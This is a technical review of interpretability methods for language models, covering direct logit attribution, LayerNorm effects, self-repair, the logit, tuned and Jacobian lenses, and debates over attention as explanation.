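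Only differences between logits affect the output probabilities, so researchers usually subtract the average logit or compare two tokens. In models that normalise each sublayer's output, such as OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, they have to include that normalisation in the calculation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the heads' contributions summed to 3.05 times the correct total when the calculation left out this step, and to 0.9999 times the total when the calculation included it.

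Class activation mapping, a method from 2016, splits an image classifier's score for a class such as "dog" into shares. It works on networks that end with a grid of positions, each holding a list of feature values. The network averages the features over the grid and takes a weighted sum to get the score. Both steps are linear, so the score splits exactly into one share per grid position, and researchers draw the shares over the photograph as a heat map. But the link between a grid position and a region of the photograph is an assumption, because earlier layers have already mixed information from across the image, and the features at a position can depend on pixels far from the matching spot.

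### A component with no share can still matter

Suppose two components write $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$ to a stream with two entries, and the output direction for some token is $(1, 0)$. The stream is $(3, 4)$, and dividing by its root mean square, about 3.54, gives the token a logit of $3 / 3.54 \approx 0.85$. The first component's share is 0.85 and the second's is 0.

If we remove the second component, the stream becomes $(3, 0)$, its root mean square falls to about 2.12, and the logit rises to 1.41. The second component had lowered the logit by 0.57 even though its share was zero, because it made the vector longer and so increased the divisor.

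Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a general formula for cases like this, where no later layer responds to the removal. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{share}$$

where $\Delta\text{share}$ is the change in the component's own share, measured with the original divisor. In the example, $S/S'$ is $5/3$ and $\Delta\text{share}$ is 0, so the logit rises by two-thirds of 0.85.

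Trained models seem to use this effect. Some neurons in the last MLP, known as confidence neurons, have large output weights but change every logit by about the same amount. Their shares nearly vanish once we subtract the average logit, but they can still make the model less confident by increasing LayerNorm's divisor. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) held three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium at their average activations, and the model's predictions got worse. Doing the same in a version without LayerNorm made no difference.

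Baroni and colleagues also compared each GPT-2 Small attention head's share with the effect of subtracting that head's output at the end and recalculating the divisor. Over 1,000 passages, the average gap was 49% of the average size of the effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. McGrath and colleagues keep the divisor fixed when they define a component's direct effect, so under their definition the share has no error. Both groups are correct about the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether a component's influence on the divisor counts as part of its direct effect.

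Freezing the divisor can make a removal look less harmful or more harmful. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by deleting a few unusually large activations at the inputs to attention layers. In a 340-million-parameter model, the average score on four benchmarks fell from 28.9% to 4.5% with the divisor recalculated, but only to 15.2% with it frozen. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 47.1% to 28.9% with the divisor recalculated and to 22.3% with it frozen. Reporting only one version may therefore overstate or understate the damage.

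### Shares that later layers cancel

Shares can mislead even when the divisor barely changes. Elhage and colleagues noted that information in the stream persists "unless another layer actively deletes it". They saw hints of such deletion in some MLP neurons, whose output weights pointed almost opposite to their input weights, which may free space for later layers.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear case in a small four-layer model. Almost all of one first-layer head's output stayed in the residual stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote vectors in the opposite direction and removed about 91% of it. To check that the six heads were responding to the first one, the researchers removed its output from the input these heads used to compute their values. The third layer's attention then left 91% of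 the output in place, compared with 12% normally.

On text from the training data, the first head's share had a correlation of −0.70 with the erasing heads' responses to it. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's share. Someone who looked only at the first head would therefore overestimate its lasting influence on the logit.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts designed to mislead the attribution. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completed with "bottom". The first head had a large share in the preference for "bottom" over "top", but that share hardly changed when the team fed the head unrelated text. The head favours "bottom" whatever the prompt, and later heads remove most of that preference, so its large share doesn't show that it worked out the answer. The shares of other heads with large contributions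 did change when the team replaced their inputs.

The sum was correct throughout because it included both the positive share and the negative ones. Treating one large share as evidence that the head had used the prompt would be a mistake. The team chose the prompts to cause this mistake, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is. The experiment also covers only one head in one small model.

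Later work suggests that cancellation is widespread. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added. The typical cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' vectors was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. When the researchers strengthened one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more, so the reversal is at least partly a response to that output.

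Of the strongest directions in a layer's output, the next layer cancelled some almost completely and reinforced others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several possible features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context, but they didn't test this. They also measured the vectors rather than the vectors' effects on logits, so we can't use their figures to correct a particular component's share. The pattern was absent from Microsoft's Phi models and from GPT-2, which many interpretability studies use.

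Cancellation also makes it hard to say how many components a prediction depends on. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) splits the logit of the predicted token among individual neurons and attention channels in 18 models. In the median model, the shares that opposed the prediction added up to seven times the net total, so the shares that supported it must have added up to eight times the net total. A prediction seems to depend on thousands of components if we measure each share against the sum of all their absolute sizes, but only on dozens if we measure it against the net total. By the second measure, 53 components account for 90% of a prediction in Oskin's main model, which is the size of GPT-2 Small.

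The smaller number may not be right, because when the supporting shares add up to several times the net total, a longer list of components could "carry" several hundred percent of the prediction. Oskin's interventions are better evidence that few components matter. Removing 13 particular components changed the answer, while removing 13 random ones didn't. The model still produced the same token when he kept just eight components at the final position and set every other neuron and attention channel there to zero. Keeping eight random components didn't reproduce the token in any of the 115 predictions he tested.

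### Self-repair

When researchers ablate a component, later components often make up for some of the loss, which is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues studied it in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport a person plays. For every attention and MLP layer, they computed its share of the top token's logit. They then replaced the layer's output with its output from other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

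They expected the fall to be at least as large as the share, because removing a layer should remove its share and might also damage the layers that depend on it. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller. In one case, replacing the output of attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to add more to the logit than usual. Some later MLPs that had been lowering the top token's logit now lowered it less. At middle depths, these responses together restored about 70% of what the ablation took away.

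Rushing and Nanda looked for the same thing in single heads and on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{share}$$

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports this compensation, called self-repair, in several model families, but the amount varied a great deal from token to token. On some tokens, removing a head that had supported the logit even raised it.

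Part of the repair came from the divisor, which usually shrinks when a head is removed, as in the example with two components and in Drori's sparse circuits. In one model, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head with no attention or MLP layer after it and still found repair, which only the final LayerNorm could have caused. Across many layers, they estimated that this effect offset about 30% of a head's share, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Another part came from neurons that had been counteracting the head's output and had less to counteract once the head was removed.

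Rushing and Nanda doubted that the repair had a single explanation because it was so variable. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that it does. On their account, components always oppose another component in proportion to its signal, rather than switching on when it fails. Ablating that component reveals this by removing its signal.

An ablation alone can't separate these explanations, because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal gradually. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the answer. They then moved those neurons from their normal values ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda = 0$) to the values for the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$), and measured the contribution $E$ of other parts of the network at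 each step. If a part switched on only when the signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. If it opposed the signal in proportion, the contribution would follow a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is what the part contributes at the midpoint, and $\gamma$ is negative if the part opposes the signal. Of the 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at intermediate values reasonably well.

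This is good evidence for constant opposition in that task. It also complicates Oskin's view that the opposing shares are mostly housekeeping rather than part of the answer, since at least some opposing components respond to the answer itself. But Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task and one position in the text, and they selected components whose output weights pointed toward words about truth or falsity. They attribute at most 4.5% of the repair they checked to the divisor, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. The type of intervention may explain some of the difference, because replacing one answer's signal with the opposite answer's doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector.

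*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests at least two kinds of repair. One experiment on Pythia-410M removed ten heads one at a time. Backup heads contributed more, while heads that had been suppressing the answer gradually stopped. A second experiment left those ten heads in place but blocked their direct input to particular later heads. The suppressing heads still suppressed the answer less, but the backup heads hardly responded. The signal that backup heads react to therefore doesn't seem to come directly from the heads they replace. Their response could still follow a straight line like the one Ahmad and colleagues found, if the signal reaches them indirectly.

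A component's small share of the sum is a poor guide to what it would do if other components were removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model must name the right one of two people. A backup head added only 0.07 to the difference between the two names' logits, but 0.21 when the main heads for the task were removed.

### Models without LayerNorm

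Direct logit attribution wouldn't need to freeze the final LayerNorm divisor if that divisor never changed. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, showed that GPT-2 Small can work with constant divisors. He replaced the divisors with constants and continued training on about 500 million tokens. The model recovered when he replaced them gradually, but not when he replaced them all at once. The final model scored 29.5% on HellaSwag, compared with 30.0% for a model that had the same extra training and kept LayerNorm.

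Baroni and colleagues extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, with a small loss in prediction quality. In their version of GPT-2 Small, the 49% gap between a head's share and the effect of subtracting it at the end fell to zero, because the two quantities are algebraically equal when the divisor is constant.

A more informative test involved attribution patching, which uses the model's derivatives to estimate the effect of swapping an activation without running the swap. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for many of its errors. Baroni and colleagues found that it was no more accurate without LayerNorm, so the errors probably come from the attention and MLP layers. Those layers also still respond when we ablate an earlier component. Removing LayerNorm therefore makes a component's share equal to its direct effect, on either definition, but not to the effect of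 ablating it.

Unlike the originals, the new models are overconfident, and their confidence neurons no longer have any effect. Heimersheim suggested that freezing the divisor in an ordinary model probably doesn't hide important behaviour, because GPT-2 Small adapts so easily. The confidence neurons are evidence against this, since freezing the divisor would hide how they work. He also said nobody knew whether findings from the altered model would hold for the original.

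Leaving the final normalisation out of a new model may be harder. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) explains that a model without it can reduce its training error by making all its logits larger, so their scale may keep growing. An extra term in the training objective largely prevented this growth.

### Direct effects and total effects

The best defence of direct logit attribution is that it measures a different quantity from ablation. The total effect of removing a component is the change in the output when everything after the component can respond. The direct effect is the change through the direct path alone. McGrath and colleagues show that ablation measures the total effect, and that the share direct logit attribution assigns to a component equals the direct effect of setting the component's output to zero with the divisor frozen. The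 two results can therefore differ without either being wrong.

Ablation can also give the less useful answer. Suppose one head writes the correct name, and a second head would write it if the first one didn't. Ablating the first head changes nothing, so its total effect is zero even though it wrote the name in the original run. We should use the head's share of the sum to find out where the name came from, and its total effect if we want to stop the model from producing the name. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with perfect backup is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. The answer depends on which kind of importance we mean.

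This defence succeeds, but it also limits what users of the method can claim. Only components at the final token's position can have a share of the answer, because everything from earlier positions has to pass through an attention head first. If an MLP retrieves "basketball" while the model processes "Jordan", and an attention head copies it to the final position several words later, the method assigns a share to the head and none to the MLP.

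Even at the final position, later components may contribute more to the output directly while depending on what earlier ones supply. *reward-lens* compared each component's share of the sum with the effect of swapping its activations, across all 64 attention and MLP layers of the scoring models it studied. The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated in some tests and moderately negatively correlated in others. For one model's helpfulness score, the last three MLPs had the largest shares, but swapping activations had the largest effects in the first two layers. The comparison used only one pair of answers for each quality scored, so the exact correlations are uncertain.

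With the final divisor frozen, the shares give exactly what each component's output adds directly to the logit in a single run. They don't establish that the component responded to the prompt, that its contribution persisted through the later layers, or that the model needed it. Those claims require an intervention, and some researchers now report both attribution and intervention results. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), for example, uses direct logit attribution with a frozen divisor alongside a test that replaces each sublayer's output with its average. Attribution graphs are meant to trace indirect paths as well, by treating more of the network as linear.

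## Whether the final readout can be applied to earlier layers

While direct logit attribution takes one component at a time, the logit lens applies the final readout to the whole residual stream at an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last:

$$\text{logit lens}(x^\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x^\ell)$$

This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers usually look at the few highest. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020, in *interpreting GPT: the logit lens*. The post started from the architecture. GPT-2's predictions are a linear function of its final activations, so one can try the same function on earlier ones. The post then pointed to the results, which made intuitive sense because the readings looked like guesses that improved from layer to layer. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, these results are evidence of plausibility.

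*J-Space*, an introductory article, explains that the formula gives the token the model would produce if all later layers contributed nothing. With RMSNorm, the lens also ranks tokens by the total share that direct logit attribution assigns to the embedding and the first $2\ell$ sublayers in each final logit, because the divisor is the same for every token. Both statements hold for any weights, but they don't show what the later layers do with the vector, or what it contains in a form that the unembedding can't read.

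We can treat the reading as the content of a middle layer only if we assume that the layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. The architecture gives the vectors at every layer the same number of entries, but it doesn't make their directions mean the same thing. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, and at the end of the network the first stands for "the" and the second for "basketball". A middle layer could still store "basketball" as $(1, 0)$, which the logit lens would decode as "the", as long as a later layer adds $(-1, 1)$ to turn it into $(0, 1)$.

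### Models where the logit lens failed

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on BLOOM, GPT-Neo and OPT-125M. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token at many layers was the input token. Like GPT-2, these models have an additive residual stream and a linear readout, so the architectural argument doesn't predict the difference in results.

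Belrose and colleagues also measured bias, the lens's tendency to favour certain tokens regardless of the text. They averaged the lens's predictions over many texts and compared the result with the average of the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they used differed by only 0.0068 bits.

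Their replacement, the tuned lens, first passes the vector through a learned map:

$$\text{tuned lens}(x^\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell x^\ell + b_\ell)$$

The tuned lens uses a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, trained separately for each layer so that the lens's output matches the model's final prediction. This corrects the bias that comes from applying the final readout directly to earlier layers, and it accounts for changes of coordinates between layers. But the training favors a lens that predicts the final answer, even when the model hasn't computed that answer by that layer.

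Other researchers have built methods that rely on the logit lens's assumption. DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) reads a prediction from an earlier layer and favours tokens that have become more likely by the last one, on the idea that factual knowledge shows up late in the network. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested DoLa and two other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, whereas the original studies had used only a handful. Across the three methods, many models showed no improvement and some got worse. Because DoLa also depends on where facts appear in the network, its failure on a model doesn't prove that the lens misread the earlier layer. These results do show that success on a few models is weak evidence about the rest, even when they share a design.

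### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed a different correction. The team, at Anthropic, wanted to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including ones it never says. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts with a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at that position and at later ones. For small changes, the Jacobian $\partial x^L_{t'} / \partial x^\ell_t$ describes the effect at position $t'$. The J-lens averages these matrices and applies the average to the stream:

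$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x^L_{t'}}{\partial x^\ell_t}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(x^\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell\, x^\ell)\big)$$

The average covers all starting positions, all later positions and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, taken from text like the model's training data. In the main experiments, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team measured the effect at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier. The result is one matrix per layer, which replaces everything between that layer and the readout.

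If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore call the J-lens a "principled refinement" of the logit lens, since it allows for changes of coordinates between layers. In the basketball example, the later layer adds $(-1, 1)$ times the first entry, so

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

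and the J-lens correctly reads "basketball".

That works because the later layer in the example is linear. In a real model, the derivation leaves two gaps. First, a derivative describes small changes, but the lens multiplies the whole vector by it. In the earlier toy stream, sublayer B adds the amount by which its input exceeds 4, so an input of 6 becomes 8. The derivative at 6 is 2, and multiplying the input by it gives 12 rather than 8.

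The second gap comes from averaging. Suppose the later layers turn a direction into "yes" in half of all contexts and into its exact opposite in the other half. The average effect is zero, so the lens misses a direction that matters every time. Gurnee and colleagues average because they want to measure the model's general tendency to output a word, not how it uses a concept in one particular prompt. But the calculus then provides only a matrix to try, and experiments must test whether that matrix finds concepts the model uses.

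### Looking for steps with a known answer

To check readings at middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues used prompts where the model has to work out an intermediate concept before it can answer. For example, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the concept of a spider, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Six sets of prompts like this covered multi-step facts, word associations, translation, order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes and typing errors. Each lens was scored by how high the intermediate concept ranked at its best layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for multi-step facts and associations but substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing on associations and rhymes.

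The tuned lens did badly because it showed the answer without the intermediate steps. On a prompt where the model had to identify Mars and then answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". At the earliest layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in predicting the output came from $b_\ell$, a vector that is the same for every input.

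The order reverses when the lenses are tested on predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens is then the best at every layer, as its training would suggest, and the J-lens is worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues call this "a feature rather than a defect", which is reasonable for their purpose, since a lens that showed the next word at every layer would hide the steps before it. But which lens is more accurate therefore depends on the task, so a comparison of them has to specify the task.

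### Swapping one concept for another

Finding "spider" in a reading doesn't show that the model uses the spider direction to count legs. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts inside the model. Each token has a J-lens vector, which is its row of $W_U J_\ell$. For two tokens such as "spider" and "ant", put their vectors in the columns of a matrix $V$. The swap is

$$c = V^{+} x, \qquad x' = x + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

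where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ holds the strengths of the two concepts, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. Everything in the stream at right angles to the two vectors stays the same.

After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. A test on 50 two-step questions swapped in a concept chosen at random from the same category. The answer changed to the correct one for the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the logit lens and tuned lens directions worked much less often.

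The swap might instead change the answer directly, because the vector for "spider" might contain a little of the vector for "8". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. If both worked for the same reason, they should start to work at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

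Another experiment used directions that the team found without the J-lens. For each intermediate concept, they averaged the activations from prompts that implied it in different ways and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They then split this direction into its best approximation by a sum of 25 J-lens vectors with positive weights, and the remainder. The approximation contained only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when the team held the relevant J-lens components fixed.

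This is better evidence than the readings. The split could easily have gone the other way, since most of the variance was in the remainder. It also distinguishes what the stream contains from the part of it that the later layers use for a given task, which an architectural argument can't do.

In a larger-scale test, the team also deleted the stream's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, across a range of layers. They spared the vectors for any token the model was about to say, so that they wouldn't just be blocking the output. With the heaviest deletion, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly fell. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps. That fits the idea that the removed components hold intermediate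 results, because written steps can hold them instead.

Swaps didn't always work. In another test, the team swapped countries, months, animals or number words in prompts that asked for facts about them, such as a country's capital. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures occurred when the original concept's J-lens vector was already weak before the swap, so the model may have represented the concept along some other direction.

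### What survives the averaging

Two later papers ask what the averaged matrix picks out. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average of Jacobians needn't behave like any of the matrices that went into it. They describe how strongly the lens responds to a direction $v$ as a product of three numbers:

$$\|J_\ell\, v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

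Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect of adding $v$ to the stream. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ and the context coherence $\rho_c$ both lie between 0 and 1. $\rho_\tau$ is high if the effect points the same way at all later positions, and $\rho_c$ is high if it points the same way in all contexts. The lens therefore gives more weight to concepts such as the topic of a document than to ones that change from word to word, such as parts of speech. It also gives less weight to a concept whose effect depends on the context, as in the yes-or-no example above or the paper's own example, a prompt that includes "today is opposite day".

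The product is an identity because the definitions of the three numbers cancel to leave the left-hand side, so it would hold even for random matrices. The informative result is that, in four open models, the strongest J-lens directions scored higher on all three numbers than random directions did. They were also more neatly ordered by the three numbers than the directions from three standard methods. The test covered one layer in each model. It supports the account of what the lens selects, but it doesn't show that the selected directions are the ones a model reasons with.

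Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, compare the averaged Jacobian with the best linear prediction of the final stream. They use a known theorem that the two are equal when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, since a few entries can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues allow for this with an error term, which they measured in Qwen3-8B. The error was largest in the early layers and shrank toward the output.

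The theorem also helps explain why the J-lens and the tuned lens can disagree, though their training targets also differ. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda illustrates the difference with basketball. Regression estimates what the final layer usually contains when the model is representing basketball, including what later layers tend to compute from it. The derivative measures which outputs become more likely when that representation is strengthened very slightly. Such a small change doesn't trigger the further processing, so the result stays closer to what the stream contains now.

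One possible improvement is to average the Jacobian within groups of similar activations, which could keep some of the effects that cancel in a single average. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the eight matrices with learned weights.

### Replications

Nanda and two junior researchers rebuilt the J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 prompts. They had to write new test questions because Qwen is weaker than Claude and can't do all the same tasks. The translation and typing-error results replicated. The association scores looked poor, but Nanda counts them as a success because the test accepted only one answer and related words ranked high. The rhyme and arithmetic results did not replicate, which he says could be due to mistakes in the experiment or to the model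 being weaker.

The result on two-step facts is harder to interpret, because swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer's own vector always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that may be related in a simple linear way. Gurnee and colleagues ruled out this explanation for Sonnet 4.5 by comparing depths, but it remains open for Qwen. The evidence that the lens finds a separate reasoning step therefore comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

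Nanda also looked at where the improvement over the logit lens comes from. Anthropic tested a version of the J-lens that counts only the effect on the current position. It was only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the gain came from counting later tokens. This fits Nanda's Michael Jordan example, because "basketball" is unlikely to be the very next word after the name. On this evidence, counting later tokens explains more of the method's success than the change of coordinates that motivated it. However, the Anthropic team told Nanda that the current-position version looked better than the logit lens in earlier layers. Their scores may not capture this because they are based on each lens's best layer.

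Yan and colleagues tested similar versions on Qwen3-8B. They counted how many combinations of layer and position had the intermediate concept among the top ten tokens:

| Effects included in the average | All six tasks | Multi-step facts |
|---|---|---|
| Current and later positions | 18.71 | 16.58 |
| Current position only | 17.07 | 13.28 |
| Later positions only | 15.02 | 16.75 |

Leaving out later positions loses a fifth of the readings for multi-step facts, but across all tasks the current position alone does nearly as well as the full lens. Yan and colleagues didn't include the logit lens in the comparison, so the figures are not evidence for or against Nanda's point. They do suggest that the balance between the two effects depends on the task. When the team kept only the 20% of position pairs with the largest Jacobians, the overall count rose to 22.14, so many of the pairs in the standard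 average seem to add noise.

In an attempt to reproduce the method on GPT-2, the J-lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Fitting GPT-2 Small's lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference. The original paper had already reported that the J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, so this part of the result agrees with it.

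The J-lens also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places ahead. This result is harder to dismiss, because the J-lens averages over effects on later positions. Still, the next tokens are often function words and punctuation, while the lens is meant to find concepts the model may never output. The GPT-2 tests didn't include finding or swapping intermediate concepts. The logit lens was also first shown to work on GPT-2, so it is hard to beat on that model.

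The size of the GPT-2 models could also matter, since they have only 124 million and 355 million parameters and may do little multi-step reasoning in a single pass. But a web tutorial, *The Jacobian lens*, ran Anthropic's six sets of prompts on an open model with 0.8 billion parameters, and the J-lens beat the logit lens on all six. On typing errors, the J-lens scored 0.781 and the logit lens 0.432, where 1 means that the lens always ranks the concept first. The tutorial tested only readings, not swaps. Its model is only about twice the size of GPT-2 Medium, so the choice of metric seems a more likely reason for the conflict than size alone. Running the same prompts on GPT-2 could settle the matter.

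Elsewhere the J-lens has only a small advantage over the logit lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both lenses on Minerva-7B to look for answers that the model seemed to have but didn't give. The J-lens found them on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21, a difference that could be chance ($p = 0.125$). Gurnee and colleagues themselves say that the logit lens captures much of the same content and is very useful in practice, though less reliable in earlier layers.

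### Early layers and missing words

In roughly the first third of the network, J-lens readings are noisy and mostly meaningless. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether this is because the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or because the lens can't read what they contain. The errors Yan and colleagues measured suggest the second explanation, since a linear map approximates so many layers poorly.

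The Anthropic team fed Sonnet 4.5 blends of two country names' embeddings, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. In the early layers, the activation shifted smoothly as the blend changed. From about 38% of the way through the network, close to where the J-lens starts to work, it stayed near the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This measurement didn't use the J-lens, so it suggests that the model itself changes at that depth. But the early layers could still contain concepts in a form that the lens misses.

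*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a similar pattern in nine models that process images and text. The readings rarely matched the model's output in the early layers and increasingly matched it within a middle range of layers. But the paper used the readings to help choose where that range begins and ends, so part of the match results from that choice.

The lens can also name only concepts that are single tokens. When a model was considering blackmail, the J-lens showed "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens", which builds a direction for a longer word by averaging activations from passages where that word would come next. It worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens got much worse as words got longer. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the answer instead of the intermediate steps. Which concepts have single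 tokens depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and Nanda's team found one that means "what does this mean" in the readings for ambiguous sentences.

A correct reading doesn't show that the model is using the concept for its current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages. The name of the language appeared in the readings about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answers to the first two tasks, with García Márquez becoming Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

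Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with fixed-width lines and break them in the right place, which requires it to track their length. While it did this, almost no numbers appeared in the J-lens readings, and swapping the number directions didn't move the line breaks. When the team asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

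## Whether attention weights show which words a model used

Researchers use lenses to translate what a vector contains and attention maps to show where the contents came from. At each position, an attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can attend to, and the weights are positive and sum to one. The argument for these maps is that a word with a weight of 0.6 should therefore account for 60% of the output.

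The statement about averaging is an identity, but the conclusion about words needs three more premises:

- Each position still stands for the word that was there in the input.
- The averaged vectors are of similar size.
- No other route carries a word's information to the output.

None of these follows from the architecture, and each one fails in some trained models.

### Shuffled weights and unchanged predictions

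In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the argument on a simpler design than the transformer. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text forwards and backwards, producing one vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer then averages these vectors with weights $\alpha_t$, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, detecting diabetes from hospital notes and answering questions about news stories.

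They first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change to the word, and the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the gradient was about 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation with deletion was about 0.30.

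Jain and Wallace also tried an encoder that processes each word separately before attention. The correlation between attention weights and gradients on IMDB rose to about 0.65. Some of this agreement comes from how they computed the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, so in the simple encoder a word's gradient contains its own attention weight as a factor. Correlation with the effect of deleting words doesn't have this problem, and it was also about 0.375 higher on average than with the BiLSTM, so the argument from architecture works better when the encoder keeps words separate, as its first premise assumes.

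Jain and Wallace then changed only the weights. In one negative film review, the model gave a high weight to "waste". Randomly shuffling the weights among the words typically changed the predicted probability by only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the prediction. For this review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and left the prediction at 0.01. They found such very different weights for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was the notes on patients with diabetes, where a few words reveal the answer and changing the weights did change the prediction.

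### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. The model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, so no trained model had produced the alternatives. A second explanation also does not show that the first is false.

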